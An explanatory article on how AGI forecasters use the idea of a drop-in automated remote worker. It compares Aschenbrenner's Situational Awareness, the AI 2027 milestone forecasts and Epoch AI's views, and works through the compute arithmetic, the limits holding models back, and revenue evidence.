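# The Automated Remote Worker in AGI Timelines and Takeoff Models

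## What forecasters mean by an automated remote worker

A drop-in remote worker is a hypothetical AI system that could take over a job a person now does entirely through a computer, without the employer redesigning any work around it. Since 2023, much of the public argument over when artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely an AI with the full range of human intellectual ability) will arrive has been about when someone will build such a system. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, popularized the phrase in 2024 in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of *Situational Awareness*. The agent he imagines joins a company, goes through the same onboarding as a human hire, messages colleagues on Slack and uses the company's software. Given a big project, it works alone for the equivalent of weeks and completes it.

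A company that buys ordinary automation has to change its procedures to suit the tool. Aschenbrenner expected a "drop-in" worker to need very little of this tedious integration, and less capable AI models to need a great deal of it before they brought in much revenue.

### A worker and a worker's tasks

An accountant who works from home for a company of sixty people might spend a week closing the month's books. On Monday she downloads the bank statements and matches them against the ledger. Eleven payments have no match, so on Tuesday she messages the people who made them. One of them, a sales manager, doesn't answer until she rings him. On Wednesday a supplier's bill looks twice as large as it should. She remembers that the same supplier billed two months at once last spring, checks, and splits the charge. She spends Thursday on a video call with the auditor. On Friday she writes a page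 for the finance director on why the margin fell, then goes back to Wednesday's bill to answer the director's questions.

Software that automates tasks can do much of that week's work, such as matching the payments and drafting the Friday page. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of AI progress, opens with agents at about this level. A user tells one to open a budget spreadsheet and add up the month's expenses, and it checks back before buying anything. The accountant now spends her time exporting files, reviewing matches and ringing the sales manager, but the company still employs her. A drop-in replacement would take over her login and do the whole week's work, including the parts that aren't in any job description, such as realising that Tuesday's silence calls for a phone call. The company would not have to change anything else about how it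 works.

The work left to humans limits how much automation can speed up a job. If software did 70 percent of the accountant's work instantly and she did the other 30 percent at her old pace, she would close the books at most 3.3 times as fast (1 divided by 0.3). The limit is 10 times at 90 percent automation and 100 times at 99 percent. At 100 percent this limit disappears, and the employer can run as many copies of the software as it can pay for. Aschenbrenner applies the same reasoning to AI research in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, the next part of *Situational Awareness*, where he argues that human researchers remain a major bottleneck with anything short of full automation.

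People who doubt the whole-worker picture can also use these numbers. The ceiling rises from 3.3 to 100 while a human still holds the job, so an employer could see very large gains before anything that could be called an automated remote worker exists. Which description fits better depends on how soon the last few percent of the job is automated after the rest.

The two ways of counting also cover different shares of the economy. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, had OpenAI's model GPT-4o label every job task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, as remote or not. It labeled about 34 percent of tasks remote, but only about 13 percent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote, and 18 percent had all of their top three. A much-cited earlier study by Dingel and Neiman found that people could do 37 percent of US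 jobs, accounting for about 46 percent of wages, entirely from home. Epoch AI suggests that the discrepancy arose because the pandemic loosened standards for what counts as adequate remote work. The exact figures are uncertain, since a model produced the new labels and a human checked only a small sample. But much remote work is evidently part of jobs that also require someone on site, where an AI could take over tasks for years without being able to replace the worker.

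### Why remote work

Forecasters who ask only about remote jobs don't have to predict progress in robotics. General-purpose robotics has lagged well behind language and vision, as Epoch AI notes, so a large share of knowledge work might be automated before physical jobs are. A forecast of when AI could do every job would depend mostly on robotics.

Remote workers also receive and deliver their work through software. The accountant's colleagues deal with her through messages, documents and calls. An AI that could operate a computer as a person does, including joining calls and using the same applications, would need no further equipment to do her job. Her employer would judge the AI's work the same way it judges hers, by what it receives through those channels.

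The remote job that matters most to these forecasts is AI research. Researchers at the leading companies read papers, think up experiments, write the code to run them, interpret the results and start again. *Situational Awareness* stresses that they can do all of this virtually, though the experiments require computing power. An AI able to replace any remote worker could therefore replace the people who build AI, so the forecast is about more than employment.

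### A trigger, a finishing line and a unit

Forecasters have used the automated remote worker as a trigger for faster AI progress, as the milestone that marks the arrival of AGI, and as a unit for counting AI labor.

Before forecasters spoke of remote workers, Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, proposed that they ask about a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, meaning AI that can do essentially all the human activities behind scientific and technological progress. PASTA could be one system or many working together, and Karnofsky did not think it required AGI. He focused on it because it could start a feedback loop. Today's computers help with innovation, but a slowly growing human population still limits it. PASTA systems could have ideas themselves, including ideas for making more and better PASTA systems, which would then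 have more ideas.

Karnofsky (2021) soon identified the weakest point in his own argument, in *Weak point in “most important century”*. He accepted that the consequences follow if AI can automate everything that scientific progress requires, but asked what would happen if it could automate only 99 percent. This is the same problem as the accountant's leftover work, with much higher stakes.

Forecasters distinguish timelines, which are forecasts of when a capability arrives, from takeoff, which is how fast AI advances after that. Someone can expect long timelines and a fast takeoff, or the reverse. In *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, Inference Magazine describes one measure of takeoff, the time between AI that can perform 20 percent of the tasks humans do and AI that can perform all of them.

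The fastest takeoffs in this literature usually involve a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates because AIs improve algorithms, without needing more chips. When automated researchers find a more efficient algorithm, the company's existing chips can run more copies of them, or smarter ones, which then find the next improvement. Progress keeps accelerating only if each round's gain in research ability more than offsets the greater difficulty of the next round's problems. Aschenbrenner thinks the evidence favours acceleration, and *Situational Awareness* describes automated researchers compressing a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He also says limited computing power for experiments is probably the most important bottleneck.

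The threshold for an automated remote worker dates from *AI Timelines* (Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil, 2023), a debate about the year in which AI systems would be able to replace "99% of current fully remote jobs". The wording came from one of Ajeya Cotra's slide decks. "Current" fixes the list of jobs, so new occupations cannot change the threshold, and 99 percent allows for a few exceptions. Even with the question defined this clearly, the three participants gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years.

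The words "able to" in that question also matter, because work is automatable when existing AI could do it, but automated only when AI is doing it. The accountant might keep her job for years after it becomes automatable, because her employer is slow, the auditor objects, or the law requires a human signature. Cotra remarked in the dialogue that 2023 had brought roughly the AI products she had pictured for 2021. Kokotajlo agreed that products had come slowly, but thought AI companies could put new capabilities to work internally much sooner than they could ship them to the public. *What will be left for us to work on?*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, denies that any milestone a company reaches in its lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. That claim is about automated work, so it could be true even if the shortest of the three forecasts for automatable work had been right.

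Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Kannegieter (2024) dates to 4 June 2024 in *AI Timelines and National Security*, gave the automated remote worker its memorable name and made heavy use of the idea as a unit. Its forecasts are in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. One OOM is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is a factor of about three. If a company acquires ten times as many chips and also finds algorithms that reach the same result with a tenth of the computation, its effective compute grows a hundredfold, or 2 OOMs. *Situational Awareness* estimates that more computing power and better algorithms each add about half an OOM a year, for a combined tenfold increase a year.

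To convert computing power into a number of workers, forecasters start with a stock of chips. Because companies own several generations of chips, analysts state the total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. (Aschenbrenner used the older A100 as his unit, and expected training clusters alone to approach or pass 10 million A100-equivalents by 2027.) Forecasters then estimate how much text those chips could generate when running the AI, and divide by the rate at which a person thinks. Aschenbrenner assumes this rate is about 100 tokens a minute, a token being a word or a piece of one, so chips that generate 100 million tokens a minute count as a million people thinking at once. *Situational Awareness* uses this kind of reasoning to estimate perhaps 100 million human-researcher-equivalents. The calculation rests on the large assumption that a token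 from the AI is worth as much as a token of human thought.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, defined the trigger more narrowly. Its first milestone is the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AGI company does, much faster and more cheaply. In *AI 2027* the leading company runs 200,000 copies, which the scenario treats as equal to 50,000 of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. That is 1.5 million top coders at normal speed, or 7.5 for each copy. The company's algorithmic progress speeds up only about fourfold, because research needs more than coding.

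The scenario's dates rest partly on the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the horizon mainly on software tasks. According to *AI 2027*, as of April 2025 the horizon had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. A model with an eight-hour horizon on software tasks could not necessarily complete an accountant's workday, which can include dealing with colleagues such as a sales manager.

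Because one phrase now covers all three uses, a claim about one is easily mistaken for a claim about another. AI researchers make up far less than 1 percent of remote workers, so AI could replace 99 percent of remote jobs without replacing any AI researchers. It would then have passed the threshold for automating remote work but not the one that triggers takeoff. The reverse could also happen. In *AI Timelines*, Cotra thought that developers could speed up AI research by training AI directly on machine-learning engineering, without a human-like ability to transfer skills between fields. Accountants would then keep their jobs through at least the early part of the takeoff. Aschenbrenner mostly treats the two thresholds as one, describing AGI in one place as automating "all jobs that could be done remotely" and in another as fully doing the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Worker-equivalents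 can be calculated even for an AI that does only half of everyone's job, given a conversion rule.

### Four positions

Aschenbrenner argues that chatbots will plausibly become drop-in remote workers by 2027, and that these workers will then automate AI research. The change would come from growth in effective compute and from "unhobbling", his word for removing limits, such as the lack of memory or tools, that keep models from using abilities they already have.

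Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast a series of milestones instead of a single arrival. The series starts with automated coding inside an AI company and ends with superintelligence, and each milestone speeds up progress to the next. When they published, 2027 was their most likely year for this sequence, but their medians were later.

Forecasters who build on researcher Tom Davidson's takeoff model track the share of tasks that AI can do. They expect AI progress to speed up as that share rises, with no single moment when an automated remote worker appears.

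Ege Erdil and others associated with Epoch AI expect the automation of remote work to take longer, because AI may still have weaknesses that prevent it from fully automating its own research. They expect the largest effects to be in the wider economy. Epoch AI estimates that automating all remote work would at least double US output and might well multiply it by ten.

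## The case that chatbots become remote workers once their limits are removed

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, reached his 2027 date in two steps. He extrapolated the growth of effective compute and concluded that AI companies would soon train models far more intelligent than GPT-4. He then argued that GPT-4 was already intelligent enough to do a good part of many people's jobs, but a few fixable limits held it back. His prediction of a remote worker depends more on the second step. He thought such a worker would need a somewhat better model than GPT-4, but "possibly not even that much better".

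### Adding up the orders of magnitude

*Situational Awareness* bases its figure for compute growth, half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, on Epoch AI's estimates for leading training runs over a decade and a half. Most of that growth came from companies spending more. Moore's law, even at its best, added only 1 to 1.5 OOMs in a decade. The best data on algorithmic progress comes from image recognition, where the computation needed for a given result also fell by half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars.

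Four years at those rates gives 2 OOMs from compute and 2 from algorithms, for a total of 4, or a factor of 10,000. Aschenbrenner's headline figure is about 5 OOMs, which is ten times larger. He considered 2 more OOMs of compute very likely by the end of 2027, on a training cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, and thought 3 plausible at $100 billion or more. For algorithms, he estimated 1 to 3 OOMs, with a best guess of 2. Together, these estimates give a range of 3 to 6 OOMs.

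| Source of growth | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |

He doesn't explain why he chose 5 over 4. Compute at the top of its range would give 5 (3 plus 2). The length of the period also accounts for most of the gap. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, four and three-quarter years before the end of 2027, so the trend alone, at one OOM a year, gives 4.75.

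He compares this figure with the 4.5 to 6 OOMs between GPT-2, released in 2019, and GPT-4. In his analogy, GPT-2 wrote like a preschooler and GPT-4 like a smart high-schooler. If that jump took models so far, another 5 OOMs should take them past people with PhDs. The argument is much weaker at the low end of his range, because 3 OOMs is only two-thirds of the smallest estimate for the previous jump. The next jump also has to come more from algorithmic improvements than the last one did, and these are hard for outsiders to check because the leading companies have stopped publishing them.

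### Memory, time to think, and a computer

Someone who has to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind will usually get it wrong, even if she could solve it on paper. Language models had the same limitation until researchers began asking them to write out their reasoning. *Situational Awareness* estimates that this change alone was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on maths and reasoning problems. Aschenbrenner's best evidence for unhobbling in general comes from METR's tests of agents built on GPT-4. The base model completed 5 percent of the tasks, and the version OpenAI first released completed 20 percent. By mid-2024, further training and better tools had raised that to nearly 40 percent with the same base model.

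Aschenbrenner judged these gains to be at least roughly as large as those from compute or from algorithms, and he counted them in addition to the 5 OOMs. He expected them to turn a smarter chatbot into a coworker once developers had dealt with three remaining limits.

One limit was that a model starts with no information about its employer. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a clever new hire who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read the company's documents or talked to anyone on the team. Such a person isn't much use yet but will be in a month. He thought very long context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) might replace that month of learning. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens, GPT-4 up to 32,000, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro more than a million. When researchers gave Gemini a dictionary and grammar of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, it learned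 to translate into Kalamang about as well as a person could from the same materials.

Since then, AI companies have added memory to their products. ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, and coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code read notes files about the project they are working on. These features mostly work by storing text and adding the relevant parts to the model's context, without changing the model itself. Aschenbrenner had noted this gap in a footnote in 2024. He wrote that people turn what they have just read into lasting skill by practising, but that developers had no equivalent way to move what a model picks up in context into its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

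An AI with notes could recall, as the accountant did, that a supplier had billed twice before, provided it had written this down and its search found the note when the odd bill arrived. The accountant's sense of whose figures need checking would be much harder to write down.

Another limit was time to think. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or about 24,000 tokens in half a working day and 240,000 in a forty-hour week. He estimated that GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens, or a few minutes of thought, before it lost coherence. Reaching millions of tokens, or months of work, would take about 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. He cited a 2021 study of the board game Hex in which 1.2 OOMs of extra test-time compute could replace 1 OOM of training compute. If the same ratio held for language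 models, the 4 OOMs would be worth about 3 OOMs of training compute, very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He suspected that a modest amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a score, might be enough to teach it to plan and to catch its own mistakes.

The essay's prediction about test-time compute has held up better than anything else in it. Three months after the essay, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised one model's score on a hard mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's May 2026 review of the essay's predictions, counts the one about test-time compute as confirmed.

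Competition maths suits this method because every problem has a known answer, so a computer can do the scoring. A computer can also score much of programming by running tests on the software. Kannegieter, writing in Lawfare two months after the essay appeared, objected to Aschenbrenner's use of AlphaGo, which improved at Go by playing against itself. He argued that most real tasks lack Go's clear winner. The accountant's page on why the margin fell has no known answer to check against, so a model could think about it for the equivalent of a month and still need the finance director to judge the result.

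The last limit was that chatbots couldn't use a computer, and Aschenbrenner considered this the most straightforward to fix. Anthropic released a model that could operate a screen in October 2024. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with an agent that completed 87 percent of the tasks on one test of web browsing and 58 percent on a harder one. By 2026 Anthropic was selling Claude Cowork as well as Claude Code. Drawing on the company's share prospectus, Asianet Newsable's *AI Firm Anthropic Files for IPO Following Sharp Revenue Growth Surge* describes both as products designed for complex tasks.

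An agent that can operate software correctly also needs a login, and someone has to decide what it may do with that login and who checks what it did. Companies have already had a long time to answer the same questions for human employees. Anthropic doesn't claim to have built systems that independently carry out complex, multi-step professional work, and its prospectus presents them as something the company aims to build.

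### The predicted jump in economic value

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner used the word "schlep" for the tedious work of integrating weaker models, and he thought it plausible that this work would take longer than the unhobbling. The drop-in worker would then arrive while companies were still integrating earlier models, and the value they got from AI would rise abruptly, in what he called a "sonic boom".

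Suppose the accountant's company needs two years to connect an AI assistant to its ledger and retrain the staff, after which productivity rises 25 percent. If a drop-in worker goes on sale after one year, the company has seen little of that gain and can abandon the project, because the drop-in worker requires neither integration nor retraining. Its benefit from AI goes from almost nothing to a whole accountant's output within months. If the drop-in worker takes ten years to arrive, the company will have had the 25 percent gain for eight of them, and the jump is smaller. The prediction therefore depends on how quickly companies adopt assistants compared with how quickly drop-in workers arrive, and Aschenbrenner called the lag in adoption "a big uncertainty".

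He still expected companies to use weaker models in the meantime. In Situational Awareness' *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he noted reports that OpenAI's revenue had doubled in six months, to an annual rate of $2 billion in February 2024. Extrapolating that growth "very naively", he estimated that one of the big technology companies would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026, with models that were powerful but still short of AGI. To check whether this was plausible, he considered an AI add-on for Microsoft Office, the kind of product that leaves workers in their jobs. If a third of Office's 350 million paying subscribers bought it for $100 a month, it would bring in about $140 billion a year.

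Anthropic's accounts, published ahead of its planned stock-market listing, allow a rough test of Aschenbrenner's revenue projection. Its revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. The second-quarter figure is an annual rate of about $46 billion, less than half of what Aschenbrenner had projected for the leading company by then.

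Anthropic's revenue, however, grew much faster than his rule implies. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). That is a twelvefold rise, whereas doubling every six months would give a fourfold one. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, put the annualized revenue in November at $81 billion.

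Companies spent heavily on AI without waiting for a drop-in worker. More than half of the Fortune 500 each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, Cyprus Mail reports. Asianet Newsable gives a net revenue retention rate of about 900 percent, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times what they had a year before. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the sonic boom, in which the difficulty of integration keeps revenue low until a drop-in worker arrives.

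A milder form of the argument still holds. Anthropic credits its growth partly to Claude Code and Claude Cowork, which act more like workers than a chatbot does, and Aschenbrenner expected revenue to accelerate as models became easier to put to work. Programming is an unusually easy place to start. Programmers already keep their work as text, with a record of every change and automatic tests, so a coding agent takes little work to integrate. Companies may be slower to deploy agents in accounts or legal departments.

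There is certainly room for a jump. Anthropic estimates that knowledge workers accounted for more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025, and $81 billion is about 0.2 percent of that. For a Fortune 500 company, $100,000 a year is a small sum, less than many pay one senior engineer.

But room for a jump in spending does not guarantee one. If each new agent takes a little less work to integrate than the one before, spending will rise steeply without a sudden jump. Companies that have already set up logins and permissions for today's agents will also have less to gain all at once from later ones. Anthropic's quarterly figures so far look like a steep climb. Its revenue grew about 2.5-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026 and about 1.5-fold between the second and third, and the company has warned investors that its growth rate could fall.

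### Objections to the unhobbling argument

Aschenbrenner admits that unhobbling is hard to measure on the same scale as compute, but he understates the difficulty. Each of his figures holds only for the test that produced it. Training on human feedback made a small model as popular with human raters as one more than 100 times larger, and written-out reasoning was worth a factor of 10 on maths, but multiplying the two factors would be meaningless. Each improvement, such as giving a model the use of a computer, can also be made only once, and Aschenbrenner himself says that unhobblings are "likely finite". Trend lines can be extrapolated to a more intelligent model but not from there to an employee, so his forecast requires more than the belief in straight lines on a graph that he says is enough.

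A defender can answer that Aschenbrenner named specific obstacles, and that anyone can check whether developers have removed them. By that standard he has done rather well. The 2027 date then depends on his judgment of how long three engineering problems would take to solve, and on there being no other obstacle.

Kannegieter proposed a fourth, reliability. Language models sometimes make things up, and an AI researcher that builds on its own fabrications will soon produce nothing of value. He counted a single use of the word "hallucination" in the essay's 165 pages. Reliability matters more for a worker than for a chatbot because a long job gives errors more chances to occur. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a 100-step job without an error only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it will do so 90 percent of the time. This calculation assumes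 that nobody catches the agent's mistakes, but human workers catch some of theirs, and AI could too. Aschenbrenner was counting on models learning to correct themselves, and reasoning models do some of this. Tests on real work are needed to show how much they do over a long job.

The term "unhobbling" also implies that the model already has the ability. METR's results support this up to a point, since the same base model's score rose from 5 to nearly 40 percent. But Aschenbrenner's own explanation suggests that models still lack some of the skills needed for long projects. He notes that the internet contains hardly any records of a person's complete thoughts over a month of work, so models would need a new kind of training to learn those skills.

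Whether the ability is latent or new affects when remote jobs could be automated. If it is latent, one simple fix could release it for every remote job at about the same time. If it is new, developers may have to build practice material and a way of scoring it for one kind of work after another, and accounting could be automated years after programming. DeepSeek's result doesn't settle which is true. The model improved without studying human-written solutions, which suggests that much of the ability was already present, but it practised maths and its gains were in maths, so other kinds of work may still need their own training.

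Kannegieter went further and denied that language models could reason at all. He argued that giving a model tools doesn't teach it which one to use, and that breaking a problem into steps helps only if the model picks the right steps. He cited, among other evidence, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which the best model in July 2024 scored 43 percent and people averaged 84. The best models have since passed that human average, and reasoning models learn to pick their own steps in training, so his claim that models can't reason at all now looks wrong. His doubts about their judgment in unfamiliar situations are harder to dismiss, because office work is still very different from solving puzzles with one right answer.

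Kannegieter's objection to the school-grade comparison is stronger. He observed that a high-schooler can't write a grocery list in iambic pentameter but can be trusted not to invent court cases for a legal brief. GPT-4 beat most high-schoolers on their own exams, yet no company could have hired it as an office junior. Aschenbrenner answers that the model had the intelligence but lacked the memory, time and tools. That may be right, but it makes the comparison very hard to test, because any gap between a model's exam results and its usefulness can be attributed to hobbling.

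One of his successful predictions shows the problem. He expected models to overtake PhD-level experts within a generation or two on GPQA, a set of science questions so hard that people with PhDs in other fields barely beat chance. Dubach counts this prediction as confirmed too, but employers still can't give a model a job and leave it to work on its own.

Aschenbrenner saw "a very real chance" that a shortage of training data would stall progress. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and one of the largest public collections of web text contained only about 30 trillion after a basic clean-up. Repeating the same text helps for a while, but the benefit falls to almost nothing after about 16 passes. He expected companies to get round the shortage by having models learn as students do, working through problems and trying again after a mistake, instead of skimming ever more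 text.

Kannegieter described this as faith that somebody would find a solution. Reasoning models have since partly justified that faith, because practice on problems with checkable answers doesn't require a growing supply of web pages. His stronger point was that most expertise has never been written down, and that some experts couldn't write theirs down if they tried. Much office work depends on this kind of knowledge. For example, no public document records that the sales manager ignores messages in the last week of a quarter but picks up if you ring him before nine. An AI could learn this as the accountant did, by working there, so the argument returns to onboarding.

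### The 2027 date in December 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecast has about a year left to run. He first calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and later says that "we are on course" for it. He also warns that the error bars are large and that unhobbling might stop at expert chatbots. Kannegieter fairly complained that these warnings follow much more definite headlines. Still, the claim of plausibility looks better now than it did to many readers in 2024, because developers have taught models to reason at length and use computers, and businesses have bought the results in enormous quantities.

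AGI in Aschenbrenner's broader sense, covering all remote jobs, looks unlikely by the end of 2027. It would require rapid progress in learning on the job, where developers have achieved least, and in work that nobody can score automatically. AGI in his narrower sense, covering only AI research and engineering, is a more open question, since much of that work is coding, which agents have had the most training in. He thought the narrower kind would be enough to bring about the broader one, because automated researchers could remove the remaining obstacles to automating other remote jobs.

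The argument would not be much weaker if the predicted date turned out to be wrong. In an addendum, *Situational Awareness* recommends being uncertain about how many OOMs AGI requires and deriving the year from that. It estimates that the 2020s will deliver more than 10 OOMs and that progress will then slow to a fraction of that pace. Companies can go from million-dollar training runs to hundred-billion-dollar ones only once, and the gains from designing chips specially for AI will also run out. It therefore puts the single most likely year for AGI in the late 2020s. If no drop-in worker has appeared by the early 2030s, the same reasoning implies that one could be a long way off.

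## The case for a ladder of milestones from automated coding to superintelligence

If an AI that can only do AI research is enough to bring about AI that can do every other remote job, as Aschenbrenner believed, a forecaster can set aside jobs such as accounting and focus on how AI research gets automated. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues did this in AI 2027. They divided the process into four milestones. For each gap between milestones, they estimated how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI, and how much faster they would go with the AI they had already built. By their median estimates, research that would take humans more than a century unaided would take about a year with AI.

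### Four milestones

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, starts with the superhuman coder and defines it more exactly than the scenario does. Using 5 percent of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, and each would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. Such an agent can build and run experiments but may have little idea which ones are worth running. Choosing experiments and interpreting the results takes what people in the field call research taste.

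A superhuman AI researcher also has research taste. It can do the whole job of the best human researcher, with the same requirements for speed and numbers. A superintelligent AI researcher is better than the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that researcher and the company's median one. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead in all mental work. In any field, it is twice as far above the best human professional as that person is above the median professional.

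Coding comes first because nobody has an equally cheap way to check whether an experiment was a good idea.

The dates in the table assume a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the scenario, and no growth in training compute. The progress multiplier is how many times faster a company improves its algorithms with AI than its human researchers would alone. The last column gives the estimated time those humans would need, without AI, to reach the next milestone. Ranges are 80 percent intervals.

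| Milestone | Forecast date | Date in the scenario | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 | 5 | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
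| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 | 2,000 | |

The four-year gap between coder and researcher is an average over several guesses about what the coder would lack. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 percent chance that it would lack nothing, because people are bad at predicting which skills will turn out to be hard. They give a 25 percent chance that it would need only new practice environments, which human engineers could build in about two years. They give a 30 percent chance that it would need environments that also take much more computing power to train on, and a 30 percent chance that it would face a real scientific problem, such as learning from far less data. They guess that either of the last two would take about five years.

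### How 19 years become less than four months

Human researchers would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. The company's AI multiplies their pace by 25 at the start of this step and by 250 at the end. If the multiplier stayed at 25, the step would take about nine months. If it were 250 throughout, the step would take less than one month.

In the simulation the multiplier rises exponentially as progress accrues, so that halfway through, with 9.5 years' worth of research done, it has reached 79 (25 times the square root of 10). The time for the whole step is then

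(19 ÷ 25) × (1 − 25/250) ÷ ln(250/25) = 0.76 × 0.9 ÷ 2.303 ≈ 0.30 years,

or about 3.6 months. The first half of the research takes 2.7 of those months, and the second half takes less than one. The same formula turns the 4 years before this step into about five months and the 95 years after it into about two. That makes a little over ten months from superhuman coder to superintelligence, close to the simulation's median of about a year.

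The arithmetic behind the 19 years is sound, but the figure depends heavily on a guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that when AI first matches the company's median researcher, the field will have about ten years of research behind it, measured at the 2025 pace. They guess that humans would need five more years to get from there to a superhuman researcher, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The next step is by definition twice as big, so they multiply by 1.5 twice more. That takes the total from 15 years to almost 34, a difference of 19. They also work through the case where humans would need ten years instead of five. The total then doubles at each stage, the gap grows to 60 years, and the step takes 11 months instead of 3.6. Their simulated range for this step runs from two weeks to 56 years. Professional forecasters they consulted from the firm FutureSearch expected it to take a year.

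The multipliers rest on judgment too. A superhuman coder would speed up the writing of code about a hundredfold, by their estimate, but research as a whole only fivefold, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to choose them. For the superhuman researcher they first multiplied together a list of separate speedups and got 417, which they decided "feels too high". They preferred two other methods, which drew on small surveys of AI researchers and gave 26 and 24. They were surprised at how well these agreed. But both methods include the same factor of 2.5, for raising everyone to the level of the best researcher, and that factor comes from half the median answer of eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. (They reject the objection that whatever AI can't speed up must cap the total, since better-chosen experiments make all the other work count for more.)

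The forecast is still useful because anyone who thinks the multiplier should be 10 or the gap 60 years can put those numbers in and see how the result changes. That is much harder to do with a claim like "automated researchers will be a big deal". But the one-year takeoff is the middle of a very wide range of guesses.

### The remote worker arrives in July

The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. In January 2027 its newest model, Agent-2, triples the company's pace of algorithmic progress, and OpenBrain keeps the model in-house. Agent-2's successor, Agent-3, automates coding in March. By June most of the human staff can no longer contribute usefully, and the company makes nearly a year of algorithmic progress every month.

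The chapter called "The Cheap Remote Worker" comes only after this. In July OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than the model it uses internally and costs a tenth as much. Companies nearly stop hiring new programmers, and almost every white-collar profession has several credible startups promising to disrupt it. The accountant's employer gets its first chance to replace her four months after OpenBrain automated its own coding.

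The release of Agent-3-mini is a by-product of a takeoff that is already under way. Copies of Agent-3 working inside OpenBrain's data centres produce Agent-4, the superhuman researcher of the September chapter, and that work would have gone on at much the same speed if OpenBrain had never sold a remote worker. The most obvious way for sales to matter would be to pay for more chips, but Kokotajlo and Lifland hold training compute fixed in the takeoff forecast. Agent-3-mini's consequences in the story are mostly political and financial. The public hates it, and investors put in billions.

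A model that OpenBrain built to do AI research might not be good at accounting. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect many skills to carry over once an AI is extremely good at research, and they estimate that extending its skills to all other fields is about half the size of the 19-year step. But in July, OpenBrain doesn't yet have even a superhuman researcher. If skills carry over less than they expect, Agent-3-mini could be a superb programmer that can't do accounting, and it wouldn't be the remote worker that the chapter's title describes. The milestones before and after the remote worker could still happen on schedule, which is the clearest difference from Aschenbrenner's account.

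### The date of the first milestone

If the superhuman coder arrives late, the milestones above it will too. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated the superhuman coder's arrival date in two ways.

Their simpler method extends METR's time-horizon trend. In March 2025 the best public model could do software tasks that take a person 15 minutes, with 80 percent reliability, and they assumed this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. They then had to guess what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median was ten years of work, with an 80 percent interval from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic's median was six weeks.

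The other method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems on which models were already approaching human scores, and adds time for what the benchmark leaves out. Lifland added 18 months of progress at the 2024 pace for longer projects, 3 for very large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made tests, 7 for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and 5.5 for factors he hadn't thought of, plus a few smaller items.

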